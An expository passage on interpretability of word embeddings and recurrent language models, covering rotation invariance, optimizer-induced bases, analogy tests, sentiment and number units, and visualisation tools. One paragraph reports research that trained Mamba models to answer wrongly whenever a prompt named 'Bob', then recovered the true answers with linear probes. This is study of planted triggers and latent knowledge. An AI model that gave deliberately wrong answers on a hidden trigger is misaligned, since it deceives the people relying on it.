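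We can remove the freedom by convention. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) does this for a word2vec-type model with K dimensions by fixing the vectors of K context words in advance. Any K words will do, as long as their fixed vectors form an invertible matrix. If we fixed them to be the coordinate axes, each coordinate of a word would be its score with one chosen context word, because the model scores a word and a context by the dot product of their vectors.

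We can name every axis in the recurrent example in a similar way, by taking "cats" and "cars" as reference words and choosing R so that their embeddings become (1, 0) and (0, 1). The embedding of "cat" then becomes (1, −1), which is "cats" minus "cars". The axes now have a definite meaning, but the analyst chose it, and another analyst could choose two other reference words without changing any prediction.

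### Why hidden units are different

We can't rotate the hidden state in the same way, because the activation function acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units receive the totals (2, 0) and the activation function, φ, is the hyperbolic tangent. Applying φ and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.68, 0.68). Rotating first gives (1.41, 1.41), which φ turns into (0.89, 0.89). In general, no change to the weights makes up for this difference. So the hidden units have a privileged basis, but the embedding doesn't, because it feeds into a weighted sum. Bengio and colleagues left out an activation function after the embedding because it "would not add anything useful".

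A few changes to the hidden units still leave the model's output the same. We can reorder the units if we reorder their weights to match. With the hyperbolic tangent, we can also reverse the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which reverses the sign of its activation, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). This doesn't work with ReLU, but we can multiply a unit's input by a positive number, which multiplies its output by the same number, and divide its outgoing weights by that number.

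In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag proved that, for a broad class of recurrent networks with activation functions like the hyperbolic tangent, reordering the hidden units and reversing their signs are the only changes to the units that preserve the network's outputs. Their proof starts with the output after one step from a hidden state of zero. This output is a weighted sum of curves, one for each unit, and the curves of different units can't cancel unless the units' input weights are equal or opposite. So if two networks give the same outputs for all inputs, each unit in one must match a unit in the other with the same input weights, up to sign. The outputs at later steps then show that the recurrent weights must match as well.

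For n units, this leaves 2ⁿ × n! equivalent versions. A network with two units has 8, none of which mixes the units. A linear recurrent network, which has no activation function, has infinitely many because we can rotate its state freely.

The theorem assumes that the network has no biases, that every unit affects the output, and that no two units have equal or opposite input weights. It also allows the input to be any vector of real numbers, while a language model receives only the words in its vocabulary, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Even if it did, it would not determine a unique embedding. If we represent a word by a 1 in its own position and zeros everywhere else, the input weights in the theorem are the product of W and the embedding table, and many different tables give the same product.

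### When input and output share a table

Some recurrent models use the embedding table twice, to read the current word and to score the next one. Such tied embeddings need a separate analysis. Suppose that the model scores word j directly by the dot product of its embedding and the hidden state:

score_j = e_j · h_t

Here the embedding and the hidden state must have the same length. If we rotated the embeddings, we would also have to rotate h_t to keep the scores the same, but the activation function prevents this. For example, with a hidden state of (0.5, 0), the original embeddings score "cat" and "cats" at 0.5 and "car" and "cars" at 0. The rotated embeddings score "cat" at 0.35, "cats" and "car" at 0, and "cars" at −0.35. The predictions are different, so this is no longer the same network.

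With direct tying, the embedding therefore has the same axes as the hidden units. When hidden unit k rises by 1, a word's score rises by the value of dimension k of its embedding. One could display the dimension by listing the words that the unit makes more likely and those it makes less likely. Although the dimension is part of the network's computation, the listed words may have nothing in common, since hidden units can be polysemantic too.

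The embeddings can again be rotated without changing the scores if the model multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix P before scoring, so that score_j = e_j · (P h_t). Rotating P in the same way, along with the usual change to W, compensates for the rotation of the embeddings. If a general invertible matrix R replaces the rotation, P becomes (Rᵀ)⁻¹P.

In the recurrent model with direct tying, the activation function fixes the axes. Sharing a table is not enough by itself. For example, the log-bilinear model, which Turian and colleagues include in their comparison, concatenates the embeddings of the preceding words, predicts the next word's embedding from them, and compares this prediction with the embeddings in the same table. Because the prediction is linear, its weights can be adjusted to compensate for any change of axes.

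### Training can favour particular axes

The rotation argument is about what a trained network computes. Training might still find one orientation more often than others, and penalties on large weights are one possible cause.

Rotation doesn't change a penalty on the squares of the embedding's entries. In the example, the squares add up to 4 in both versions. The penalty does limit stretching, so Carrington and colleagues explain that adding squared penalties to both matrices of a word2vec-type model leaves only the rotations free. Without such penalties, even the overall scale can drift. Bengio and colleagues point out that if they penalised the network's other weights but not the embeddings, those weights could in theory shrink towards zero while the embeddings grew without limit, though they didn't see this happen.

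The training algorithm can also depend on the axes. Ordinary gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, the list of the error's slopes with respect to each weight. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) proves that if we rotate the data and the starting weights together, ordinary gradient descent produces a correspondingly rotated network. Adam, a very widely used alternative, does depend on the axes, because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradients.

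This makes a difference even in the first step. If the gradient is (3, 1), ordinary gradient descent moves three times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam moves equally far along both. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves equally far along both new axes, but this is now a different direction, straight along the original first axis.

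The effect can be large in transformers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, which should have no privileged basis. In a model with 200 million weights, 20 to 60 of the vector's 1,280 coordinates reached unusually large values in a typical layer. The researchers also measured kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur and is 3 for a bell curve. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. Their kurtosis was much higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the same activations were measured in randomly rotated coordinates.

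They then replaced one operation that depended slightly on the axes and rotated a trained model's weights. The model's error hardly changed, so the finished model did not depend on these axes, and something in training must have favoured them. After ruling out other causes, the team suspected the optimizer, Adam. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same small transformer with Adam and with gradient descent until both reached the same error, which took gradient descent about 16 times as many steps. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent.

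A recurrent model trained with Adam could develop a similar preference, since Adam also treats each entry of an embedding table separately. But an axis with unusually large values isn't necessarily readable. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on fitting matrices, rotating the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size. Across twelve problems, however, solutions from the standard axes were no better on average than those from rotated ones. Adam's preference for certain axes therefore seems to be a side effect of how it takes steps rather than evidence that those axes are the natural units of the problem.

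### Offsets are evidence for directions

The best-known evidence that word embeddings have meaningful structure came from a recurrent language model. In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that pairs of words with the same relationship often differ by roughly the same vector. For example, "apples" minus "apple" is similar to "cars" minus "car", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Researchers have since used such analogies as a standard test of embeddings.

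Offsets like these can't show that single dimensions are meaningful. In the original version of the four-word example, "cats" minus "cat" plus "car" is (0, 1), exactly the embedding of "cars". In the rotated version it is (−0.71, 0.71), which is again the embedding of "cars", although neither rotated axis represents number. The equation holds for every invertible matrix R because R transforms both sides.

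The analogy test is also weaker evidence for directions than its scores suggest. To complete the analogy "debug" is to "debugging" as "scream" is to "screaming", the program computes "debugging" minus "debug" plus "scream" and looks for the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result. Linzen (2016) tested this on word2vec embeddings in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. In 93% of cases the closest word was the third word of the question, here "scream", and in another 5% it was the second. The method gives useful answers only because researchers normally exclude the words in the question.

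With those words excluded, the average accuracy was 60%. Linzen then compared this with methods that ignored or reversed the offset. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word was right 70% of the time, and even moving in the opposite direction was right 45% of the time. So "cars" may be the answer just because it is close to "car", whether or not plurals have a consistent direction.

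Reversing the questions gave further reason for doubt. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities and their states, it fell from 69% to 17%, though much of that drop is unsurprising because many cities share a state and their offsets can't all be the same. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals and their countries, where each word should have only one partner.

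Some of the evidence holds up under these checks. The full method always did better than the simpler programs, which did poorly on superlatives, so success on superlatives is more likely to depend on the offset. Among three versions of word2vec, the one with the lowest overall accuracy, 53%, had the largest advantage over the simple programs. A good analogy score is therefore not necessarily good evidence for consistent directions. A better way to identify a number direction in a recurrent model would be to average the differences between the words in many singular and plural pairs, then test the result on pairs left out of the average.

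### Testing a single dimension

A word-intrusion test uses people's judgments to measure whether a dimension is readable. Researchers take, say, the five words with the highest values on a dimension and add an intruder, a word with a low value. They shuffle the six words and ask people which one doesn't belong. If the dimension represents animals, the list might be "cat", "dogs", "horse", "cows", "sheep" and "bus", and most people will pick "bus". Someone guessing at random would be right one time in six.

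The test examines the axis itself, so it can distinguish a readable embedding from a rotated one, which the network's predictions can't. However, it uses only words from the extremes of the axis. Suppose the four-word example also contained other animals and vehicles with the same four embeddings. The highest words on the first rotated axis would be singular animals, and the lowest would be plural vehicles. People would easily spot "buses" among "cat", "dog" and "horse", so the axis would pass. But its middle value, 0, covers both plural animals and singular vehicles, so the axis is readable only at its ends. A better test would also include words from the middle.

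In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, a random rotation is less likely to leave the extremes of each axis readable, because it spreads each property over many axes. With 100 dimensions, a direction typically has only about a tenth of its length along each axis after the rotation. Randomly rotated copies of the same embedding are therefore a useful comparison. If people find the intruder as often in the copies as in the original, the original axes are no more readable than random ones, even if the score is high.

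Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, automatically compared single dimensions of BERT, a transformer, with words. They sampled 924 units from its layers and constructed the input that most strongly activated each one. Each input could be any mixture of word embeddings from BERT's embedding table, so it didn't have to match a real word but could still be compared with real words afterwards.

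The constructed inputs activated the units about 33 times as strongly as the best real words did, averaging 42.5 compared with 1.28. They were not close to any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.124 to the nearest one. In the same embedding, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", so 0.124 does not indicate shared meaning. The three words nearest to one unit's input were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate". Only inputs constructed for 250 to 450 units together came close to recognisable words.

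These units are more like embedding dimensions than like the hidden units of a recurrent network. Each is a weighted sum that BERT adds to its running vector and then rescales, with no activation function directly after it. Given the rotation argument, there is little reason to expect their axes to correspond to words, and they didn't. A unit could still represent something meaningful that isn't a word. For example, a unit for plurals would respond most strongly to plurality without any particular noun, and no word means only that.

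### Choosing readable axes afterwards

Since the choice of axes is free, one can look for axes that people find easier to read. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the data vary most, does not always help. In the four-word example, the words vary equally in every direction, so the method does not favour the original axes over the rotated ones.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes whose values are statistically independent. If the four words are equally common, a word for an animal is as likely to be plural as any other word, so the original axes are independent. The rotated axes aren't, because the second value is always 0.71 when the first is 0.71 or −0.71, but is either 0 or 1.41 when the first is 0. ICA would therefore recover the axes for animals and number, up to their order, sign and scale.

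ICA usually begins by rescaling the data so that they vary equally in all directions and the axes are uncorrelated. For embeddings centred on zero, this is essentially the constraint that Carrington and colleagues use to remove every freedom except rotation and reflection. They then fix the axes by ordering them according to the context matrix, while ICA looks for axes along which the values are as independent as possible. Their convention makes the solution unique, but it gives no reason to expect readable axes. Independence is a better guide when the properties that people care about are independent. If a text mentions animals mostly in the plural, animal and number are correlated, and ICA may return a mixture. ICA also can't identify the axes if the values along them follow bell curves, because rotating such data leaves the axes just as independent. Scale was another limit for early work.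 Turian and colleagues knew of no use of ICA on a vocabulary of 100,000 words or more, and the largest in the work they cite was 10,000.

A sparse embedding has zeros in most positions, so a reader has only a few dimensions to consider for each word. One way to find such an embedding is to penalise the absolute values of the entries, as a sparse autoencoder does. In the example, the absolute values add up to 4 in the original version and about 4.24 in the rotated one, so the penalty is lower for the original version, which has the readable axes.

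This result depends on where zero is. Suppose we write −1 instead of 0 for vehicles and singulars, so that "cat" becomes (1, −1) and "car" becomes (−1, −1). If we also halve W and adjust the bias, the network behaves exactly as before. But the absolute values now add up to 8, and a rotation by 45 degrees reduces them to about 5.66, because every word then lies on an axis. One axis has "cat" at one end and "cars" at the other, and the second has "cats" and "car". The penalty that favoured readable axes now favours unreadable ones, even though the two networks are equivalent. ICA doesn't have this problem, since moving zero does not affect independence.

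A dimension that everyone can read may still have no effect on the recurrent network. If the hidden unit in the table had weights of (2, 0) instead of (2, 1), it would receive the same input for "cat" and "cats". If all the other hidden units also had zero weight on the plural dimension, and the model had a separate output table, the embedding would still have a perfect plural axis but the network would not use it. To test whether the network uses a readable direction, researchers have to move embeddings along it and check whether the hidden states and predictions change.

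## What features have been found in the hidden states of recurrent language models?

The activation function fixes the axes of a recurrent network's hidden state, so a single hidden unit can be meaningful by itself, which usually isn't true of a single embedding dimension. Researchers therefore began by studying individual units. They found a few that are easy to interpret, but most of the information in these networks is spread over many units. In some small networks, part of the information doesn't have its own direction in the hidden state.

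### Quotes, comments and indentation

Karpathy and colleagues coloured text to find the line-length counter described earlier and several other cells. Some of the others switched on inside quotations, inside comments and strings in the Linux code, or inside the brackets after an "if". Another became more active as the code was indented further.

The quotation cell kept track of a passage of about 230 characters, although training backpropagated errors over only 100 characters at a time. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. An LSTM cell can hold a value for this long only if its forget gate, which multiplies the old value at every step, stays very close to 1. If the network adds nothing new, a gate of 0.99 leaves 10% of the value after 230 characters, and a gate of 0.999 leaves 79%.

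The evidence for these cells is the coloured text, which shows what a cell tracks but not whether the network uses that cell. One could test this directly by switching off the quotation cell in the middle of a quotation and checking whether a closing quotation mark becomes less likely.

Coloured text also covers only a few passages. In a method called top-K contexts, researchers search a large body of text for the K short phrases that end where a unit was most active. If all 20 phrases on a list end in a number and a word for people, such as "two men", the unit may respond to that combination. But the phrases may have several things in common, as may the photographs that most activate an image unit, so the list may not show which one matters. Another problem with recurrent networks is that a unit may be active because of something much earlier in the text. A top-K list for the quotation cell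 could consist of unrelated phrases if they were too short to include the opening quotation marks.

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a much larger model on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, which is usually one character. The model was a variant of the LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. They trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative reviews using the cell values at the end of each review, and one unit contributed far more than the others. Its final values for IMDB film reviews formed two distinct groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. When they coloured the text of reviews by the unit's value, from red for negative to green for positive, the colour changed with the opinion expressed.

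A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

They also fixed the unit's value while the model wrote new reviews. At 1, the reviews were positive ("Best hammock ever!"). At −1, all the samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. The training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews, which may explain the difference. These results are good evidence that the unit affects what the model writes, though the model may also have other sources of information about sentiment.

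Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, looked for information about sentiment outside the sentiment unit. Using the same trained model, they compared classifiers that had all the units, all except the sentiment unit, or only the sentiment unit.

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
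| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered performance by at most 0.66 percentage points, so the other units contain nearly all the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these did better on the Treebank than the sentiment unit alone. This comparison slightly favours the random sets, since each has 100 units rather than one. The sentiment unit is still an unusually compact summary of information that the network stores in many places.

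They removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and left the language model unchanged. Their result can't show how the model would write without the unit, so it doesn't conflict with the experiment on writing reviews.

In a further test, adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank example reduced the accuracy of a classifier that used the whole final state from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. For the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, adding one word made little difference, but adding ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. A classifier that used the average of the cell values over the whole text was hardly affected. The final state therefore reflects the sentiment of the last few words much more than that of the whole review, and a display that labels it "sentiment of the review" would be wrong for any review whose last few words differ in sentiment from the rest.

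When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, a sentiment unit appeared again with its sign reversed. The sign of such a unit is arbitrary. It is less clear why one unit should carry so much of the sentiment. Radford and colleagues suggest that the gates may contribute, since they act on each cell separately. Adam, the optimiser they used, can also favour particular axes.

### Units for singular and plural

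In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) started with a task rather than a visualisation. They tested whether an LSTM could make a verb agree with a distant subject, as in "The boy near the cars greets the guy". The LSTM had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the task.

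Two units stood out, both in the second layer. Removing unit 776 damaged performance only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 only when it was singular. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Example | All units | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
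| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Sentences from real texts | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

To see how the units work, Lakretz and colleagues plotted their gates and cell values word by word, averaged over many sentences of the same form. An LSTM updates a cell c by the rule

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t c̃_t

where f is the forget gate, i is the input gate and c̃ is the new value on offer. At "boy", the input gate of the singular unit opens and the cell takes on a negative value. Over "near the cars", the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so "cars" can't overwrite the value. The unit's outgoing weights then raise the probability of singular verbs and lower that of plural ones.

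The gates need some signal that the verb is still to come. Unit 1150 may provide this signal, because its activity rises from the subject to its verb, even if another verb comes between them, and then drops sharply. It has exceptionally positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally negative connections to their input gates, so while it is active it pushes both units to keep their values. The behaviour of the units, the effects of removing them and the weights between them are all consistent with this account, which makes it stronger than one based on coloured text alone. The main findings also held in models trained from other random starting points.

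The network also stores grammatical number outside the long-distance number units, since removing them made little difference to simple sentences. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear decoder to recover the subject's number from all the other units. It worked at the subject and for a few words afterwards, but became consistently wrong around the second noun, because those units had switched to that noun's number. Removing ten of these units together did impair performance on simple sentences. The network therefore has two features for number, one that keeps the subject's number over a distance and one for the most recent noun, and they can hold different values. The long-distance units nearly always had the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb, so a display of those units alone would not show the mistake.

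### Three ways to display a whole state

Single units this clear seem to be rare in text. Strobelt and colleagues report that they seldom found a meaningful one, apart from units that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. In an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, however, some units switched on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved, probably because the songs have a more regular structure than text.

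Their tool, LSTMVis, therefore compares sets of units. It takes the set S₁ of units that stay above the user's threshold throughout the selected phrase, finds the corresponding set S₂ for every other candidate phrase, and ranks the phrases by how many units the two sets share. If S₁ is {3, 8, 20}, a phrase with {3, 8, 20, 31} shares three units and ranks above a phrase with {3, 8}, which shares two. Ties go to the phrase with fewer extra units.

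The domain is whatever labels the user adds to the text, such as parts of speech or bracket depth. In a two-layer LSTM trained on newspaper text, Strobelt and colleagues selected "a very marked improvement", and all the matches were noun phrases, although they began with different words. Selecting a phrase that began with "has invited" returned verb phrases. To check that these results weren't due to chance, they computed S₁ for every labelled phrase in part of the corpus and projected the sets onto a plane, where noun and verb phrases formed largely separate groups. This confirms that the sets differ between noun and verb phrases, but not that the network uses the difference to predict words.

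RNNVis, a tool by Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes units by the words that change them. The expected response of a unit to a word is the average change in the unit's value over all occurrences of that word:

s(w) = average of (h_t − h_(t−1)) over all t where the word is w

If a unit changes by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 at three occurrences of "she", its expected response to "she" is the mean, 0.3. For an LSTM, the tool uses the memory cells instead of h. It then groups the units and the words at the same time, pairing each group of units with the words it responds to most. It draws the units as squares on a "memory chip" and the words as a word cloud. The domain is the model's vocabulary, and the words can be coloured by part of speech. For an LSTM with 200 units in each layer, one cloud contained prepositions such as "with"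 and "for", and another contained "would", "could" and "should".

Ming and colleagues found that each word generally changes almost every unit, and that a unit may respond strongly to a set of words. Changes to almost every unit are close to inevitable in a simple recurrent network, because every unit receives a weighted sum of all the embedding's dimensions. The sizes of the changes are more informative. An LSTM changed much less at each word than a simple recurrent network with the same number of units, which is consistent with its better memory for distant words.

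The average can hide the most important word for a unit. Suppose a quotation cell goes from −1 to 1 at an opening quotation mark and back to −1 at the closing one, and both marks are the same character. The changes are 2 and −2, so the cell's expected response to that character is zero.

The tool still helped the researchers improve a network that classified restaurant reviews. The word clouds for this network lacked obvious negative words such as "bad" and "worst", which led the researchers to check the training data. It had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, its accuracy on test reviews rose from 88.6% to 91.91%.

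The third tool, from *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019), displays a state as the next words predicted from it. For each kind of vector in an LSTM, including its gates and memory cells, a separate linear classifier learns to predict the next word from that vector alone. The display shows the most likely words as small bars, next to a rectangle coloured by their main part of speech. The colour fades towards white when the predictions are divided between several parts of speech. After "she" in the sentence "'We stand in solidarity,' she emphasized", most rectangles in the last layer had the colour for verbs. As in RNNVis, the domain is the vocabulary, but here the words are predictions rather than inputs.

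The paper measures the classifiers by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The classifier for the last layer's output reached 70, close to the model's own 66.5, so the display of that vector is nearly as accurate as the model. For the last layer's memory cells, the perplexity was several orders of magnitude higher than for most other vectors. The paper's explanation, that these cells store information for later steps and contain little about the next word, is plausible but incomplete. A linear classifier could ignore the cells and predict each word by how common it is, which would give a perplexity well below the vocabulary size of 14,787. A much higher perplexity suggests that the classifier failed, so the display isn't reliable evidence that the memory cells do or don't hold information about the next word.

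### When several time steps share a state

All three tools treat a hidden state as a description of one moment, but it also has to store information about earlier moments. In the toy model of superposition, several features shared two units. In a recurrent network, the values of one feature at several time steps can also share units, which we can call temporal superposition.

In a hypothetical network with two hidden units and no activation function, an event such as an opening bracket adds (1, 0) to the state. At each later step, the recurrent weights rotate the state by 120 degrees and halve its length.

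| Steps since the event | Its contribution to the state |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (−0.25, 0.43) |
| 2 | (−0.13, −0.22) |
| 3 | (0.13, 0) |

The first three contributions point in the same directions as the three features of the triangle. After three steps, the contribution points in its original direction again, and only its length distinguishes an old event from a new one. A bar for the component along (1, 0) would show 0.13 both for an event three steps ago and for a new event at an eighth of the usual strength.

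*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes trained networks that seem to rely on vector length alone. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but have only one state vector. They read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then had to repeat them. Giving every symbol its own direction at every position would take 270 directions, but the smallest networks had only 48 or 64 units.

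The solution they propose for these networks is to give each symbol one direction and each position a different scale. Take the triangle's directions for the symbols A, B and C, and scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the three positions. The sequence BAC is then stored as

h = 1·B + 0.1·A + 0.01·C = (−0.41, 0.86)

This vector is closest in direction to B, so the network outputs B. The network then receives B as its next input and can subtract it, leaving a vector closest in direction to A. Subtracting 0.1·A leaves C. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. The GRU can produce the scales by gradually closing the gate that controls how much of each new symbol it adds.

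No direction represents only the second symbol, because swapping A for B in the first position changes the value along any direction ten times as much as the same swap in the second position.

The researchers tested this by editing the states. In the linear test, they looked for a separate set of directions for each position. They then replaced the parts of the state for randomly selected positions with those from another sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with only those symbols changed. In a second linear test, they looked for directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols instead, and changed one symbol at a time. In the onion test, they subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both multiplied by the scale for that position.

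| Hidden units | Linear, one symbol | Linear, pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The networks repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly, so the near-zero results in the top rows aren't caused by a failure to learn the task. For the networks with 64 units, even a nonlinear decoder failed when it had to read out all the positions at once. A decoder designed to peel the layers one by one was about 98% accurate.

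This is strong evidence against the claim that networks store every feature along its own direction. It is weaker evidence against the idea that activations are sums, because the onion state is still a sum of symbol vectors and only reading it requires a nonlinear procedure. The onion edits also worked on the large networks, where linear edits worked as well or better, so a successful edit doesn't show that the description it is based on is the only correct one.

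The solution is also specialised for tasks that need the symbols back in a fixed order, and it would be a poor way to look up the fifth symbol directly. Csordás and colleagues don't know whether this solution occurs in models trained on more complex tasks, but they argue that it might, because large language models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions.

### Mamba and RWKV

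Transformers largely replaced LSTMs in language modelling, but newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV have revived interest in hidden states. These models restrict the recurrent update so that training can process all positions in a text in parallel. When they generate text, their state has a fixed size, so the computation needed for the next word doesn't grow with the length of the text.

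Recurrent language models contain two kinds of vector. One passes from layer to layer at a single word, as in a transformer, and the other, the recurrent state, passes from word to word. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied interpretability methods developed for transformers, mostly to the first kind of vector, and most of the methods worked.

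The tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer, and predictions improved in deeper layers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly showed the word the model had just read, because Mamba uses the same embedding table for input and output.

Paulo and colleagues also trained versions of Mamba to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear decoders trained only on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" could still recover the correct answers to hard questions that mentioned Bob. The decoders ranked a true case above a false one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models' activations kept information about the right answer even when their output was wrong.

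Steering had a smaller effect. The researchers took the average activations for examples with a behaviour, subtracted the average for examples without it, and added multiples of the difference to the model's activations while it answered. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 for a transformer of similar size. For some behaviours, such as flattery, steering had almost no effect in either model.

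They applied the same procedure to the recurrent state. In one example, they took the difference between RWKV's states after "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to the state just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. Steering with activation and state vectors together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state. These experiments show that directions in the state can influence the output, but they don't identify the features that the state normally contains.

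Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, look for features of a different shape. A chunk, as they define it, is a region around a typical pattern of activity in some of the units. To find the chunk for "cheese", they average the activations at every occurrence of the word and keep the set C of units that stay close to their averages. A new activation vector h belongs to the chunk if

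‖h_C − m_C‖² / d ≤ Δ

where h_C contains the values of the chosen units, m_C their averages, d is the total number of units, and Δ is a tolerance set on the training examples. Unlike a direction, a chunk has a limited extent, so doubling all the activations would usually take the vector out of it.

Wu and colleagues used this method on small RWKV and Mamba models to detect from the activations whether each of the 100 most common English words was present. Detecting the word the model has just read is a modest result, since that word's embedding already identifies it. They also detected words the model had read earlier or was about to predict, which reveals more about what it stores.

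In a small recurrent network trained on sequences containing the pattern ABCD, replacing the hidden state with one recorded elsewhere in the pattern changed the predicted letter accordingly. Replacing the state was bound to affect the prediction, whether or not chunks are the right unit, because a recurrent network has no other memory of earlier letters. A comparison with an untrained network is more informative. When CD meant different things in ABCD and CDAB, the trained network passed through a more varied set of chunks than the untrained one, as would be expected if training had created separate states for the two contexts.

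In one of their experiments on language models, Wu and colleagues set only the units for "cheese" to their average values, which made Llama 3, a transformer, more likely to write about cheese. The evidence for RWKV and Mamba comes from detecting words, so whether those models also use the chunks has not yet been tested.

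## How is it tested whether people can read a visualisation?

Many claims about readable units in recurrent networks come from researchers who noticed a pattern in text coloured by a unit's activation. Someone who has just guessed that a unit tracks quotations is not a neutral judge of its display. In a fairer test, readers do a task with a right answer, such as picking the input that strongly activates a unit, and researchers count how often they succeed. Most of these tests use image classifiers, because people can judge photographs without training. In some, a program takes the place of the human reader.

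### Matching units to a list of concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. They assembled a large set of images labelled with these concepts. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

A unit in this kind of network has an activation at every location in a grid over the image. The method takes the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations across all the images and treats those locations as its active area. The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union:

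IoU = (locations that are active and carry the label) / (locations that are active, carry the label, or both)

Both counts cover the whole set of images. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labelled with the highest-scoring one. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector in that layer.

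Suppose the images have 2,000 locations in total, which makes the unit's active area 10 locations. Lamps cover 15 locations, 6 of which are active. The score is 6/(10 + 15 − 6), or about 0.32, which passes easily. One shared location would also be enough, since 1/24 is about 0.042, even though the other nine active locations would show something else. For large concepts, the same threshold is very strict. If sky covers 400 locations, including all ten active ones, the score is 10/400 = 0.025, and the unit fails. According to Bau and colleagues, other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks compare with one another.

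To check the method's labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of those regions. They tested only units that people had already found interpretable in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attribute the method's poor result in the first layer to a lack of suitable colour and texture words on its list.

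The method therefore measures interpretability relative to a list of 1,197 labels. In effect, it replaces the human reader with a program that has only these labels and can't combine them. A unit that tracks something any person would recognise still gets a low score if the list has no label for it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) also objects that a high score doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for the matching concept.

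### Rotating the units' axes

Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units are more interpretable than random directions. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, they replaced the 256 units with a randomly rotated set of 256 perpendicular directions. The rest of the network can undo this rotation exactly, so the network classifies images just as well as before. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The further they rotated the axes, the more the number fell.

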